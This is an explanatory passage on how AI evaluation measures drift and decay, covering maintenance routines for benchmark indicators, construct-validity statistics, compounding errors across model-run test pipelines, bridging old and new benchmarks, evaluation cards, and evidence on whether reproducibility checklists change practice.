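How people use a number may matter more than whether they collect it. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, contrasts police who use crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars with managers who use statistics to reward and punish employees. The police want accurate reports so that they send cars to the right places, while employees whose pay depends on a figure have a reason to distort it. By this reasoning, the health service could safely use its 10,000 questions to find topics on which the assistant makes mistakes,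 but not to decide whether the assistant can work without a nurse.

### How much evaluations have drifted

There are good reasons to expect drift, but the evidence that it has happened is limited because most studies cover only one point in time. The reviews by Bean and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues show how common exact-match and pass/fail scoring are, but not whether such scoring replaced anything better. Language-model benchmarks may have relied on automatic scoring from the start.

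Some recent work has moved away from what is easy to count. Since 2025, researchers have run a large laboratory trial with novices, asked maintainers to review AI-written code, and begun a regular series of open-world evaluations. Simpler tests failed to separate the best models, which probably encouraged this work, so saturation may sometimes push evaluators back toward evidence that takes more effort to collect. However, METR had to change its trial of developers' productivity because many no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the more informative measure harder to obtain as the answer became more important.

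Gasser and colleagues call the decay of measures inevitable, but don't estimate how fast it happens. Researchers could look for drift in the system cards that developers publish with each new model. For every result, they could record whether a person judged it and which of the developer's stated risks it addresses, ideally without knowing the card's date. If the share of human-judged results fell while the stated risks stayed the same, that would suggest drift. But it could also mean that developers were still running the human-judged tests and had stopped publishing the results, so the researchers would need some access to unpublished results.

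## Checking measures in use and replacing them

Evaluators can look for drift in their own work more easily than outsiders can, because they also have their unpublished results. A routine for this has five steps: keeping a table of indicators, comparing easily obtained scores with a standard that takes more work to apply, checking how the scores relate to other measures, recording every change, and deciding in advance when to retire a measure.

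### A maintenance routine

The table lists every indicator from the original plan, including those nobody measures any more. In its third year, the health service's table might have looked like this:

| Indicator | Original weight | Current measure | Last human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 35% | 200 cases, read by doctors | This year |
| Proper referral | 25% | None | Year 2 |
| Users' understanding | 20% | None | Year 1 |
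| Factual accuracy | 15% | 5,000 multiple-choice questions | Never |
| Declining disallowed requests | 5% | 500 requests, classified by a model | Never |

The rows and weights stay the same when the director drops a measure, so whoever writes the annual report can see that the service measures only 55%, by weight, of what it set out to measure, and that nobody has checked either automatic score.

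In the second step, people grade a random sample at fixed intervals, using a standard that takes more work to apply. Every six months, a nurse could read 50 of the answers the model classified, and a doctor could ask the assistant 50 of the multiple-choice questions in a patient's words. The sample is random because staff who picked answers that looked odd would miss errors that look normal. Setting the dates in advance makes it harder to skip the check in a busy year, which is when the software company's maintainers stopped reading repairs.

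Small samples reveal only large problems. A nurse who finds no errors in 50 answers can be 95% confident only that the classifier's error rate is below about 6%. If the software company's maintainers read 40 repairs in each round, chance alone could change the acceptance rate by up to about 21 points between rounds, so the company would have to combine several rounds to detect a slow change.

Next, evaluators test whether scores correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones. Assistants that recognize dangers should also tend to refer people correctly, since both require judging how urgent a problem is. If scores for users' understanding correlated more strongly with answer length than with correct referral, the graders might be rewarding long answers. This check requires results from many systems, because correlations among five assistants would be mostly noise.

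A log records each change, its date, who decided on it and why. The entry for the second year might read: "We dropped the trial with the public to save $24,000, so we no longer know whether people understand the advice." A later director with more money would then know to restore the trial.

The last step is to write a retirement rule before anyone has a stake in keeping the test. The service might retire its multiple-choice questions once the three leading assistants all score above 95%, or once doctors' grades differ from the automatic scores by more than 10 points in two consecutive rounds. It should also set aside money for a replacement, or retiring the test will leave another row empty. OpenAI stopped recommending two SWE-bench tests only after its audits found serious faults, and by then developers had already reported many scores on them.

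### Separating ability from size

Models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests measure different abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical method that accounts for model size. The paper uses the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice problems such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

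The method, called the structured capabilities model, assumes that size affects a few hidden abilities and that these abilities produce the scores. In simplified form:

ability = *w* × log(size) + individual difference

transformed score = loading × ability + error specific to the task

A task's loading on an ability is how strongly the task depends on it. The transformation allows for lucky guesses and for scores that level off near the maximum. If a task measures what its designers intended, it should load on the same ability as similar tasks. In the results, counting objects and reading a table about penguins depended most on one ability, while tracking shuffled objects and sequences of events depended most on another.

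A standard factor analysis, which used neither size nor the transformation, found one dominant ability that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With the new method, the three largest abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was largely a stand-in for size. But when Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to be what broke up the dominant ability.

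Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, and the new method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in average error could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The data covered only one set of rather artificial puzzles and no safety tests. The models shared just 64 basic designs, so many were probably closely related, and the sample contained less independent evidence than its size suggests. The method also requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret. If all the tests share a flaw, such as rewarding skill at multiple-choice questions, the method may count that skill as an ability. Evaluators could use the method to find benchmarks that group unexpectedly with others, but they would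 still need other evidence that a benchmark is valid.

The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Its creators explained that the six benchmarks did not assess models' improving reasoning and agentic abilities. They left the results public, so researchers can still use them.

### Errors that build up between task and score

An agent test may use one model to write the tasks, another to play the customer and a third to judge the result. Caban proposes multiplying the validity of these three stages. If they preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, the final score preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. An evaluator who checked only the judge would think the score preserved 75%.

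Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that failures at each stage are independent. Suppose the percentages are the shares of test results that each stage leaves undamaged. If the failures all fell on the same results, 70% would survive all three stages, and if they never overlapped, only 25% would. The 42% is a reasonable middle case but not a true upper limit. Evaluators also can't use the 42% to correct a score, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for one of the judges in Im's study.

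Caban could not calculate a total for any of the four real benchmarks in the paper. Three use a fixed grading rule, so there is no second grader to compare it with. For the fourth, nobody had published a comparison with human graders. Fixed rules still need checking against human grading, since a rule that looks for the word "Paris" would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as a correct answer to a question about the capital of France.

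Adding more model judges may not help. In one study that Caban cites, two people agreed at 0.835, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single model judge reached 0.567, but a panel of three models reached 0.432. Caban also had three models classify 55 papers and quote their evidence, and 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers.

Caban recommends checking each stage against people. Experts would rate 100 generated tasks, real users would attempt at least 50 of the tasks given to simulated users, and human graders would score a sample of the results. If the product of the stages' figures is 0.5 or less, Caban advises against using the scores for important decisions without independent validation. That threshold is a judgement, but an evaluator could see from the separate figures which stage to repair first.

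### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

Even a test with no grading errors contains only some of the questions it could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

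The two imaginary models that both average 80% show the difference on a test of 200 questions. Model A always gets the same 160 right, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again gives no new information. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which only more questions would reduce. Model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right, so after one run the standard error is about 2.8 points for both kinds of accuracy, but five runs would reduce both to about 1.3 points.

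Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test even when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions, as NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, points out. The software company cares about next year's bugs, so it needs to estimate generalized accuracy, which usually has a wider margin of error.

Keller and colleagues also tried a statistical model that, like item response theory, estimates both question difficulty and model ability. On results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. The difficulty estimates can help maintain a benchmark, because an unexpectedly hard question may have a wrong answer in the key. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the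 models.

### Running the old and new tests together

Suppose the software company replaces its 200 old bug reports with 200 newer ones and stricter tests. Last year's model scored 60% on the old test, and its successor scores 52% on the new one. A manager who saw only these two figures would think the successor was worse. The company therefore runs five models on both tests, with these invented results:

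| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 60% | 41% | 19 |
| Its successor | 70% | 52% | 18 |
| Rival P | 55% | 37% | 18 |
| Rival Q | 66% | 47% | 19 |
| Rival R | 74% | 38% | 36 |

The successor beats last year's model by 10 points on the old test and 11 on the new one, so the apparent decline comes entirely from the change of test. The company should start a new line on its chart and show both scores for the year when the tests overlap. Subtracting 18 or 19 points from all the earlier scores would be risky, as Rival R shows.

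R falls from first place to fourth. Its drop is more than three standard errors larger than the average drop of the others, so chance is an unlikely explanation. R's developer may have trained it on the old bugs, or the new test may require something R does badly, such as following a project's conventions. Maintainers can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, but they could read a sample of R's repairs from both tests to see whether the old test overstated R's ability or the new one understates it.

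The company has to do this before developers withdraw the older models. It could also keep one downloadable model as a permanent reference and rerun it whenever the test software changes. If the company replaces only the grader, it can have the old and new graders score the same saved answers, which is cheaper and avoids differences between runs.

### Evaluation cards and the gaps they found

Outsiders can follow such changes only if evaluators publish enough detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present an online system that combines descriptions of benchmarks, the settings of each test run and information about models. They chose what to include by reviewing 52 papers and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff. For a claim such as "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH", a card shows that the figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version,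 as reported by Artificial Analysis. It also shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' reports contained none of these settings, and the outside evaluators' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

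Documentation of the benchmarks was sparse too. The median benchmark had information for only about three of the 28 fields in a form (10.7%). But the system had detailed descriptions of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the low median probably reflects gaps in the system's sources as well as in what benchmark designers published.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error, but a reader who saw only one of the scores would not know that the others differed.

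No benchmark had an entry for whether it was still maintained or had a successor. This field is voluntary and the system can't fill it automatically, so some benchmarks may have retirement plans that aren't listed. If the software company published its retirement rule there, other users of its test would know when to stop relying on it.

### Whether such documents become checklists

One concern is that evaluators will fill in these tables and cards without changing what they do. Reuel and colleagues partly share this concern. They say checklists cause duplicated work, and they designed their cards to draw mostly on existing sources and to remain useful when fields are blank.

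Evidence from AI research partly supports the critic. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the improvement began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists or statements. Of 35 trends, covering seven kinds of documentation at each conference, only 15 improved faster after these were introduced, about as many as chance would produce. Five of the 15 were at NeurIPS, the first to adopt a checklist, so the effect may depend on how a conference uses its checklist. Some practices were already common, which left less room for improvement.

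People who use the checklists have mixed opinions of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS asked in 2019 whether the checklist answers had helped in evaluating a submission, 34% of the responses were "yes". *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that most reviewers at language-processing conferences considered a similar checklist at least somewhat useful. Reporting at those conferences may have improved at first and then stagnated.

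Randomized trials at biomedical journals provide stronger evidence about checklists, though not about AI. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. The journal asked half of the authors to complete a checklist saying where they had reported each item, but nobody compared the answers with the manuscripts. No paper in either group met all the requirements, and reporting improved on only one of 38 items, how the animals were kept.

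One reply to the critic is that a document works better when an outside reviewer can reject a measure. The closest test is *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a small study in which an expert compared 12 manuscripts with their checklists and sent the authors specific requests. Another 12 received ordinary peer review. After revision, the first group properly reported an average of 7.0 of eight important items, compared with 5.7 in the second. The researchers had to estimate the scores of six manuscripts that editors rejected. The expert couldn't reject a paper, but the requests came with a decision letter from an editor who could, which may have encouraged authors to comply.

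Giving the same job to existing reviewers did not work. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten items to check. Across 421 published articles, reporting was no better than under normal practice. In the trial of articles with results, articles reported an average of 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. Blanco's expert was assigned specifically to this job and spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript, while these reviewers were asked to do it on top of their usual work.

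Nature's journals made a checklist mandatory in 2013. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) found that the share of animal studies reporting all four main safeguards against bias then rose from zero to 16.4%, with no such change in comparable articles elsewhere. Other editorial changes may have contributed. Authors could comply by stating that they had not taken a precaution, and this was the most common way to comply. Disclosure of the studies' weaknesses therefore improved much more than the studies themselves. An AI evaluator could fill in a card the same way, by writing that nobody had checked the automatic scores.

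None of these studies tested a reviewer with the power to reject a measure, and all of them looked mainly at what authors reported, not at whether they had measured the right thing. Such a reviewer could delay useful work or insist on unimportant details. The health service could limit these risks by giving the reviewer only the power to stop it from publishing a total under the old name when a row of its table is empty. The director could still have cut the budget, but the fourth-year report could not have presented Assistant A's 98.5 as an improvement on its original 88.2. The reviewer would need a few paid hours a year and a fee that didn't depend on approving the report.
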